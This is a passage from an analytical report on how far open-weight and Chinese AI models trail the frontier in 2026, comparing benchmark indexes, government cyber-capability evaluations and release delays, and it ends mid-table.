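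Google also limited Carbon to selected users at first. Those users had only a small, brief advantage, because Carbon was just one point ahead of Opus 5.5, and 12 days later Anthropic introduced the stronger Fable 5.2. Restricted access matters more when the model is far ahead of everything on sale.

A release delay changes the true lag between two companies in a simple way. Suppose a follower releases a model some months after the leader released an equally good one. Call that interval the public lag, and call the time for which each company could use its model before release its holding time. Then:

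true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Amazon's public lag behind Anthropic is roughly six months. With a public lag of that length, if the leader had its model for two months before releasing it and the follower released its own as soon as it worked, the true lag is eight months. If the follower also held its model back for two months, the delays cancel and the true lag is six months. If the follower waited four months, the true lag is four months.

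The months a developer holds a finished model before release can matter as much as the gap between public models. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a two-month hold corresponds to a little over two points. A seven-month hold like GPT-4's would correspond to about eight points, as much as Epoch's average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

The leader might be expected to wait longer before releasing a model, because it is under less pressure to win customers back and its model may need more safety testing if it can do more harm. But a follower can have the longer delay, as Google probably did in the summer of 2026. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported on 3 September that Google's best public model ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index, and that its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which the chief executive had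 promised for June, had still not appeared. Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among developers the next day, behind two Chinese companies, but Carbon was in first place less than eight weeks later.

Google is very unlikely to have built Carbon from nothing in eight weeks, so its September rank understated its strength. But not all of the delay should be counted as hidden strength. Gemini 3.5 Pro may have been late because it was not good enough, and nobody can use a model to defend a network while it is still in training.

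The delays cancel only for people who can use the follower's unreleased model. If Google were protecting its own systems from a rival's best AI, it could use whatever it had in-house. A ministry or an outside auditor would normally have only what Google sells, so for them the leader's holding time counts in full. In the example above, they would be eight months behind the leader even if the follower's engineers were only four months behind. A government that relies on a follower as a counterweight would therefore want access to the follower's models before release.

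## How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

People often quote one figure for both the gap between open-weight and closed models and the gap between Chinese and American models. This usually does little harm, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. After the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* put both gaps at perhaps three to five months. But the two gaps matter to different people. An auditor with enough chips can use an open-weight model, and so can a ministry that has fallen out with its supplier. A closed Chinese model mainly helps its developer, the developer's customers and the Chinese state.

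### American open-weight models and closed Chinese ones

The best open-weight models used to be American. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to figures that Epoch AI published in October 2025. That was two points below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost three above Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. By April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, at 133.5, trailed DeepSeek's open model V3, at 136.2. That August OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 in a later table from Epoch AI. An open model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scored 145.8, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released two days after gpt-oss-120b, scored 150.

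Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, is still well behind the best Chinese open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. An organisation that wants open weights but won't use a Chinese model is therefore almost three months further behind the frontier.

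American government bodies may be unable to use Chinese models. *On Kimi K3*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints an exchange on the subject between Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House and is now at OpenAI, and Emil Michael, an under secretary of war. Ball said that the departments of war, energy and commerce, among others, had blocked their employees from using Chinese AI. Michael answered that Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek's models, and had allowed waivers. If Ball is right, much of the American government could turn only to an open model like Ergo, and would not benefit from Chinese models being less far behind.

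Closed Chinese models have so far been little or no better than open ones. Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released as a closed model in September 2025, scored slightly lower on Epoch's index than the open model Alibaba had released in July. Qwen 3.6 Plus, also closed, took the Chinese lead on 31 March 2026 with 149.1 points, but it was less than a point ahead of the best open model, and Z.ai's open GLM-5.1 passed it a week later. Mowshowitz thinks Alibaba went back to open releases because its models were not good enough to compete with closed American ones, though he says he has no inside information.

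That could change if Chinese companies start to hold back their best models. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it posted the weights on 4 November. EconoTimes reports on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts new models into three release tiers by comparing them with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier. Under such a rule, open-weight models could fall further behind even while Chinese developers kept pace.

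### Open-weight against closed models

Epoch AI has measured the open-weight lag twice with the same index. From January 2023 to October 2025, the best open models trailed by an average of three months and about seven points. From January to May 2026, they trailed by an average of four months and eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The earlier seven-point gap is at the edge of that interval, so there is only weak evidence that the gap in points grew. Both lags in months use Epoch's generous rule for counting two models as level. Its strict rule gives a lag of six months for 2026.

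Those figures describe the largest open models, which need a rack of expensive chips. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier. A large ministry could keep a fallback model that is some months old, while a newspaper or a small court would probably have to accept an older one or rent servers.

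The measured gap depends more on the kind of test than on the date. Scores on 17 benchmarks, most of them collected by Epoch, put open models four to six months behind closed ones in the spring of 2026 on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. The method divides each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each step. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several steps in September 2024 that no open model reached until DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, so each of those steps gives a gap of 4.3 months. The estimate uses about 110 such gaps.

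This method measures how long each closed model's lead lasted before an open model caught up, so it leaves out ongoing leads. A closed model might be a year ahead on a very hard test, but that lead would enter the data only once an open model caught up.

The private figure may be too high for two reasons. First, people who run private tests often send them to outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and these companies sometimes serve an open model with small faults that lower its scores. Second, some private tests were less private for the developers of closed models. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through the developers' own servers during testing. Either kind of exposure would help closed models reach a given score earlier.

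Benchmarks may also understate the gap. Developers train on the kinds of task that make good benchmarks, meaning short ones with answers that a computer can check, and this improves scores even on private questions. The large closed developers have more business customers, whose complaints show them where a model fails in ordinary work. If open-weight developers rely more on benchmarks, their models will be further behind in practice than on any test. This is speculation, but it is consistent with the gap doubling when the questions are secret.

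The public and private tests share no benchmarks, but both show that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and grew until the spring of 2026. Longer histories are harder to trust. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set of tests is the wrong way to compare models from different years.

### The US government's estimates

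CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier when it came out in April. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. DeepSeek's published results, on tests it chose itself, suggested a lag of only about two months, since V4 Pro looked level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about that old.

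On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scores 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scores 1,260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time. The gap varied widely by subject. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 it scored 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

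Two months later, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The results are uneven in the same way. The table compares GLM-5.2 with V4 Pro and with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced ten weeks before GLM-5.2 came out. All figures are percentages.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
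| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96.4 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 95.7 | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience (harder science questions) | 73.5 | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software test) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private software test) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 80.1 |

The mathematics problems come from competitions for advanced high-school students and are too easy to separate these models, so similar scores on them don't show that China has caught up. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. A follower's model that can replace the leader's for mathematics tutoring may still be a poor replacement for programming.

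CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six between the two reports, but it's doubtful that Chinese models gained two months on the frontier. GLM-5.2 was clearly better than V4 Pro only in cyber operations, where CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the tasks. On every other test in the table, the two models were within about two points of each other, and GLM-5.2 did slightly worse on PortBench. CAISI also changed its set of tests. Abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the total in the May report, but the July table contains no test of it. V4 Pro had done badly at abstract reasoning, so leaving it out would tend to make Chinese models look better.

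### Objections to CAISI's figures

There are obvious reasons to suspect CAISI of bias. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces American limits on chip exports to China, and a large American lead makes those limits look successful. The headline of CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek was about the models' "Shortcomings and Risks". Chinese readers could fairly ask whether CAISI would publish a finding that DeepSeek was ahead.

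Some of its methods are open to dispute too. Its cap on text per task may lower the scores of models that reason at length, as several Chinese ones do. It gave cyber operations the same weight as all of mathematics or all of natural science. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', and it averaged the ARC-AGI-2 results differently from the test's makers.

CAISI has decent answers to most of this. It fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have dropped those DeepSeek did well on. It ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. The different averaging on ARC-AGI-2 did not favor American models either, since the official scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six percentage points higher than CAISI's. The May report also includes a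 result unfavorable to American companies, since V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability.

The best evidence comes from Epoch AI, which is outside the government and has no chip controls to defend. Its scores agree almost exactly with CAISI's. In Epoch's later table, V4 Pro scores 149.2 points, just under GPT-5's 150. Under the strict rule, V4 Pro was 260 days (eight and a half months) behind when it was released. Epoch's four-month average lag is lower because it used the generous rule and tracks the best open model on each day, which in late April was Kimi K2.6, not V4 Pro. For GLM-5.2, Epoch's scores give a lag of seven months, one month more than CAISI's.

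So CAISI's interests don't seem to have distorted the overall figure, but its choice of subjects may have made the gap look larger or smaller than another reasonable choice would. The same is true of everyone else who measures the gap.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the commanding American lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, agreed, saying that a gap usually put at six to eight months had closed to "a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). Mowshowitz answered that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. Moonshot AI's own announcement, *Kimi K3*, acknowledged that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6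 Sol overall.

Axios relied on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. K3 ranked first there for front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites and apps. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index had used Arena to make a similar claim, that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March.

That percentage has no clear meaning because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would shrink from 2.7% to about 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same. Converting the lead into votes is more useful. The leading models had ratings of about 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and a model with a 40-point lead should win 56% of the votes. Ordinary users therefore only slightly preferred the American model on the questions they asked. Most people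 don't ask a chatbot to rewrite a software tool in another language, so Arena can show near-equality while PortBench shows a twofold difference.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives better support for Fedasiuk's "weeks". K3 came third on it, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. K3 was released 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 37 days after its Fable 5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) uses those two gaps as the bounds of K3's lag, which gives 1.2 to 1.6 months. The same method gives 4.4 to 5.3 months when applied to a preliminary estimate of K3's Epoch score. Using trend lines instead of single releases gives a lag of about three months on the Artificial Analysis index and about six on Epoch's.

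The two indexes measure different things. According to scaling01, tests of agents and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and K3 was very good at both. It also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is valuable in AI research. Epoch's index gives more weight to hard problems. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

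Moonshot's own tests had similar limits. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested biology, chemistry, cyber operations or the handling of very long documents. Moonshot also ran every test at maximum effort, where K3 usually uses far more text than rival models do in similar tests.

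People who work with these models were just as divided. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon said K3 was at least as good as the best current public models, although he expected users to find it somewhat less useful than its scores suggested. Ball compared its programming ability to that of the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put it about eight months behind in pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, in which a model absorbs most of its knowledge. Mowshowitz thinks the gap is smaller in the later phase, when developers train the model to do particular kinds of work, partly because Moonshot could learn from the outputs of American models in that phase.

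Later data favor Mowshowitz. Epoch's eventual score for K3 was 157.3, almost two points above the preliminary estimate. The first closed model above that level was probably GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, which would put K3 133 days behind on the day Moonshot presented it. That lag, just over four months, is at the low end of Mowshowitz's range. Fedasiuk was right about web design and much everyday programming, where K3 competed with models a few weeks old, but wrong to extend that to frontier AI in general.

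Everyone in this argument was measuring the backward-looking lag, meaning how long ago the leading models were at K3's level. K3 was far below Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, so scaling01 also estimated when a Chinese model would match it, putting Mythos Preview at 161 on Epoch's index. The Chinese trend line would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement, and Moonshot's own, steeper trend would reach it in December 2026, eight months after. Anthropic's employees had been using a version of the model since 24 February, and counting from then would make each lag six weeks longer.

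### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the autumn of 2026

In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) complains that after K3, Chinese companies released only fast, cheap versions of their models from late July onward, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another, until the top-ten lists were almost entirely American. By October the best open model was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. In the same period, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported on a Mozilla study that put the Chinese lag at four months.

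Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists its score as 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. No previous model with open weights, or a firm promise of them, had come so close to the leading score.

When Artificial Analysis changed its tests four days later, that two-point lead over GPT-6 Astra became an eleven-point deficit. Forecasts can also depend on the choice of index. In July, scaling01 had extended the trends on the old index and found Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but the trends on Epoch's index never crossed.

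On 4 December, EconoTimes still put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The gap was by then 18 or 19 points, because Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 65 in November. Raschka's estimate that K3.1 Pro lags by 93 days looks much better for Moonshot, and it may even overstate the lag on the day of release. His 177-day figure for Ergo runs exactly from Fable 5's release on 9 June to the publication of his article on 3 December. If he also counted K3.1 Pro's lag up to 3 December, the model was only 64 days behind when Moonshot posted its weights.

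If those figures are right, a Chinese developer caught up faster than the July forecasts predicted. Raschka's numbers imply that K3.1 Pro is stronger than Fable 5, whose score on Epoch's index is within about a point of the estimate for Mythos Preview. A Chinese developer would have reached roughly that level in October, six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, rather than nine or eleven. However, the evidence comes from a different index, and K3.1 Pro was stronger on some tests than on others.

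Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the other leading Chinese model of the autumn, has received less attention outside particular fields. Cloutier and colleagues list it with Kimi K3 as an open model capable of serious programming work. Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind in cyber operations. In September, Epoch also found that open models were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a test of spatial reasoning that companies are unlikely to have trained for.

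Lower prices make up for some of the gap. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated in July that a task on its index cost $1.80 with Opus 4.8, $0.94 with Kimi K3, $0.32 with GLM-5.2 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro could make 45 attempts for the cost of one by Opus 4.8, which could offset several months of lag on work that is easy to check.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives the main estimates in order of date. "General" means a mixture of subjects.

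| Date | Follower | Source | Subject and method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Epoch AI | General, generous rule | 3 |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Epoch AI | General, generous rule | 4 |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Epoch AI | General, strict rule | 6 |
| Spring 2026 | Best open-weight models | Scores on nine benchmarks | General, public tests | 4 to 6 |
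| Spring 2026 | Best open-weight models | Scores on eight benchmarks | General, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI | General, developer's choice of tests | 2 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General, public and private tests | 8 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General, without abstract reasoning | 6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Mostly agents and programming | 1.2 to 1.6 |
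| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01 | General, preliminary Epoch score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Mowshowitz | General, personal judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |
| September 2026 | Best open-weight models | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber operations | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General | 3 |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Raschka | General | 6 |

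Most of the spread in these estimates comes from how the lag is measured. In the same spring, V4 Pro was two months behind by one measure and eight by another, and in July K3 was one and a half months behind or five. Using private tests instead of public ones roughly doubles the lag, and one of Epoch's two rules gives a lag 50% longer than the other. Someone who wants a short lag can nearly always find one by using public programming tests and measuring on the day a Chinese model comes out.

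Moonshot's lag shrank by more than two months in eight, measured on Epoch's index under the strict rule throughout. Kimi K2 Thinking was 204 days behind when it came out in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind in April 2026, and K3 was about 133 days behind in July. Raschka's figures suggest that the improvement continued with K3.1 Pro.

The gap in points did not shrink the way the lag in months did. K2 Thinking was 4.6 points below the best closed model at its release, K2.6 was 6.1 points below, and K3 was at least 4.4 points below. Moonshot took less time to reach a given level, but the frontier was advancing faster, so each month of lag meant a larger gap in capability than before. A government using an open model to counter the leader in July 2026 was about as badly outmatched as it would have been the previous autumn, even though its model was fewer months behind.

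## How large is the gap in cyber operations?

Drones and robots in an automated force receive orders and software updates over networks, so an opponent who breaks into those networks may be able to disable the machines or turn them against their owner. Forethought worries that a leader could find vulnerabilities in many weapons at once, which would depend on its skill at cyber operations. A follower could match the leader at mathematics and office work but still lose control of its own equipment because it lagged in cyber operations, and a general capability index would not show this risk.

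Of the skills that matter in a conflict, cyber operations have the best public data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on them since 2023, and its US counterpart, CAISI, does the same. Both examined the leading open-weight models in the summer of 2026.

### Short tasks and long operations

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

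The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a separate skill such as cryptography or finding software flaws. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years and eight need more than ten. Every model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, and this held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

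The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the cyber frontier. Both open models were further behind on this long exercise than on the short tasks.

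Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better a few weeks later but was still well short of the leaders. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole exercise in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six and seven of ten. Luck is unlikely to explain this difference, even with so few attempts. If K3 and the model with six completions were equally good, K3 would have one or none of their seven combined completions only about 3% of the time.

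AISI cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for a particular step or is losing track of a long plan. But small differences in reliability would produce a large gap on such an exercise anyway, because every step depends on the ones before it. If a model passes each step with probability p, then:

chance of completing all 32 steps = p^32

A model that passes each step 98.7% of the time completes the exercise 66% of the time, and one that passes each step 93% of the time completes it 10% of the time. These rates are close to those observed for the American models and K3, respectively. The formula predicts that they complete an average of 26 and 12 steps, fewer than the actual 28.5 and 17, probably because the steps are not equally hard and models tend to fail at a few difficult ones late in the chain.

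### The hardest skill

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2's overall abilities matched those of a model six months older, so by this measure it was closer to the frontier in cyber operations than it was overall.

CAISI ran two cyber tests on the newer models. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult security puzzles. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The evaluators point the model to a known vulnerability, and it has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Weak exploits only crash the browser, while the strongest achieve arbitrary code execution, letting the attacker run any program on the target. The ExploitBench score is the share of 16 possible capabilities that the model's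 exploits achieve, averaged over the 41 vulnerabilities. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not reported | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on the puzzles and far behind it at building exploits. On CAISI's scale, Mythos Preview leads GLM-5.2 by about 190 points on the puzzles and about 280 on ExploitBench.

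On the joint assessment's version of ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference was starkest at the top level, arbitrary code execution, which the best models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities and K3 achieved on none.

K3 was at least three months behind the leaders, because Mythos Preview had been well above its score since early April. It was probably no more than about five months behind, since it beat GLM-5.2, which was level with closed models from February. K3 never succeeded at the hardest exploits, whereas a ministry that knew only this lag might have expected it to succeed at them less often than the leaders.

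K3 earned its entire 32% on the lower levels, which the average doesn't show. Those levels are enough for some purposes, since crashing an opponent's software may disable a machine for a while, but taking control of the machine is much harder without the top level. K3 reached the top level in none of the 41 tasks, which doesn't prove that it never could. If the tasks were a random sample, its true success rate could be as high as 7%, only a seventh of the leaders' rate.

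Trailing American developers can have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects results from a test by the security company Irregular in which a model scores only if it completes a whole operation. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro never succeeded, though Gemini 3 Pro had led Epoch's general index when it was released.

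AISI has a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no other model AISI had tested by June completed it. Three successes against none is weak evidence of a gap between any single pair of models, because equally good models would split that way about one time in ten. Several rivals all scoring zero is stronger evidence.

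The comparison also depends on which version of a model was tested. In an earlier round of AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest short tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%, according to Digital Today, and neither completed Cooling Tower. The Mythos model in that round was probably an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, so people who compared the two companies' models that spring could reach opposite conclusions.

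### GLM-5.3

The best open-weight models soon acquired this skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although scores from different set-ups are only roughly comparable.

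Other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as the previous model at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Unlike the Japanese institute, Anthropic has some interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous, because it competes with Z.ai and criticises it for releasing the model with weak safeguards.

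*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from outside the standard benchmarks. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers had already found the flaws, so the test does little to show whether GLM-5.3 could have discovered them itself.

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, 129 days before Z.ai presented GLM-5.3. The forward-looking lag in cyber skill was thus a little over four months, or closer to five if measured to the release of the weights. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A follower that was already some months behind the trend and improved only at the trend's pace would have needed most of a year to catch up.

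AsiaOne reports that CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3's overall cyber lag at around four months, while Lee and Barry (2026) put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Their estimate uses a cyber version of Epoch's index. The general index contains almost no cyber tests, so Epoch adds 34, refits the scale and then rates each model on its cyber scores alone (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

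The two estimates may disagree less than they seem to. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) counts back six to seven months from October, to the closed models of March and April. If CAISI counted back four months from GLM-5.3's release in August, as it counted from release for earlier models, it also arrived at April. Both estimates predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

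GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, but the leading models are ahead at multi-stage attacks, which are harder. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. The scenarios weren't identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap again appears in long operations.

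### What the cyber tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure there was a route through each network. Success on them shows that a model can attack a small, badly defended system. A well-defended system might stop both the leader and the follower, or it might widen the gap between them, because a weaker model probably makes more of the mistakes that give an intruder away.

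The evidence on long operations comes from very few exercises, and AISI treats it as weaker than the evidence from its 70 short tasks. K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, which covers flaws in a single piece of software. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. A state that adapted an open model to its own networks might do better than these scores suggest.

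Irregular's *FrontierCyber* warns that saturation is a problem for cyber tests too. On CyberGym, in which models reproduce known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Epoch AI considers that test essentially saturated, so GLM-5.3's narrow win is poor evidence that it had caught up.

The lack of defensive tests is the most serious omission in cyber benchmarks for judging a counterweight. Only one of the roughly 15 benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered in June explicitly tested defence. Defenders need to find flaws before an attacker does, and Epoch knew of no public test of this that was still hard enough for the best models.

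Scattered evidence suggests that followers are closer to the leader at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the tools the project had used before.

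### Other military skills

None of these studies measured how well models plan a military campaign, control drones or analyse intelligence. CAISI's assessments cover cyber operations, software, science, mathematics and, in one case, abstract reasoning. AISI warns that its results support no conclusions about other capabilities. A follower four to seven months behind in cyber operations may therefore not be equally far behind in other military tasks.

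A few civilian tests measure similar skills. The seven-month lag on Epoch's furniture test may be a rough guide to the lag in robotics and in the analysis of aerial photographs. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This is progress in a kind of planning, but it doesn't measure the gap between leader and follower, and a game has fixed rules and a clear score.

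The gap could differ from one military skill to another. If a drone has to run a small model on board, the quality of its sensors and flight data could matter more than who has the best large model. An intelligence analyst with a slightly older model and better sources might outperform one with the newest model. Campaign planning looks less favorable to a follower, because it involves many dependent steps and nobody can check a plan quickly. The follower was further behind on The Last Ones, the exercise most like campaign planning, than on short tasks.

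## What does a given lead buy in a contest?

Tests can measure how far a follower's model is behind, such as six months or 300 points, but not how often the follower's systems would lose to the leader's. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate, and researchers have begun to pit unequal models against each other directly.

### From points to odds

On CAISI's scale, a lead of D points multiplies the odds of success by 10^(D/400). The table applies this formula to four of the gaps described earlier. Its last three columns give the leader's success rate on tasks that the follower solves 50%, 10% or 1% of the time.

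| Follower and leader | Gap in points | Odds multiplied by | Follower 50% | Follower 10% | Follower 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, public software test | 60 | 1.4 | 59% | 14% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, freelance projects | 170 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.6% |
| GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, private software test | 280 | 5 | 83% | 36% | 4.8% |
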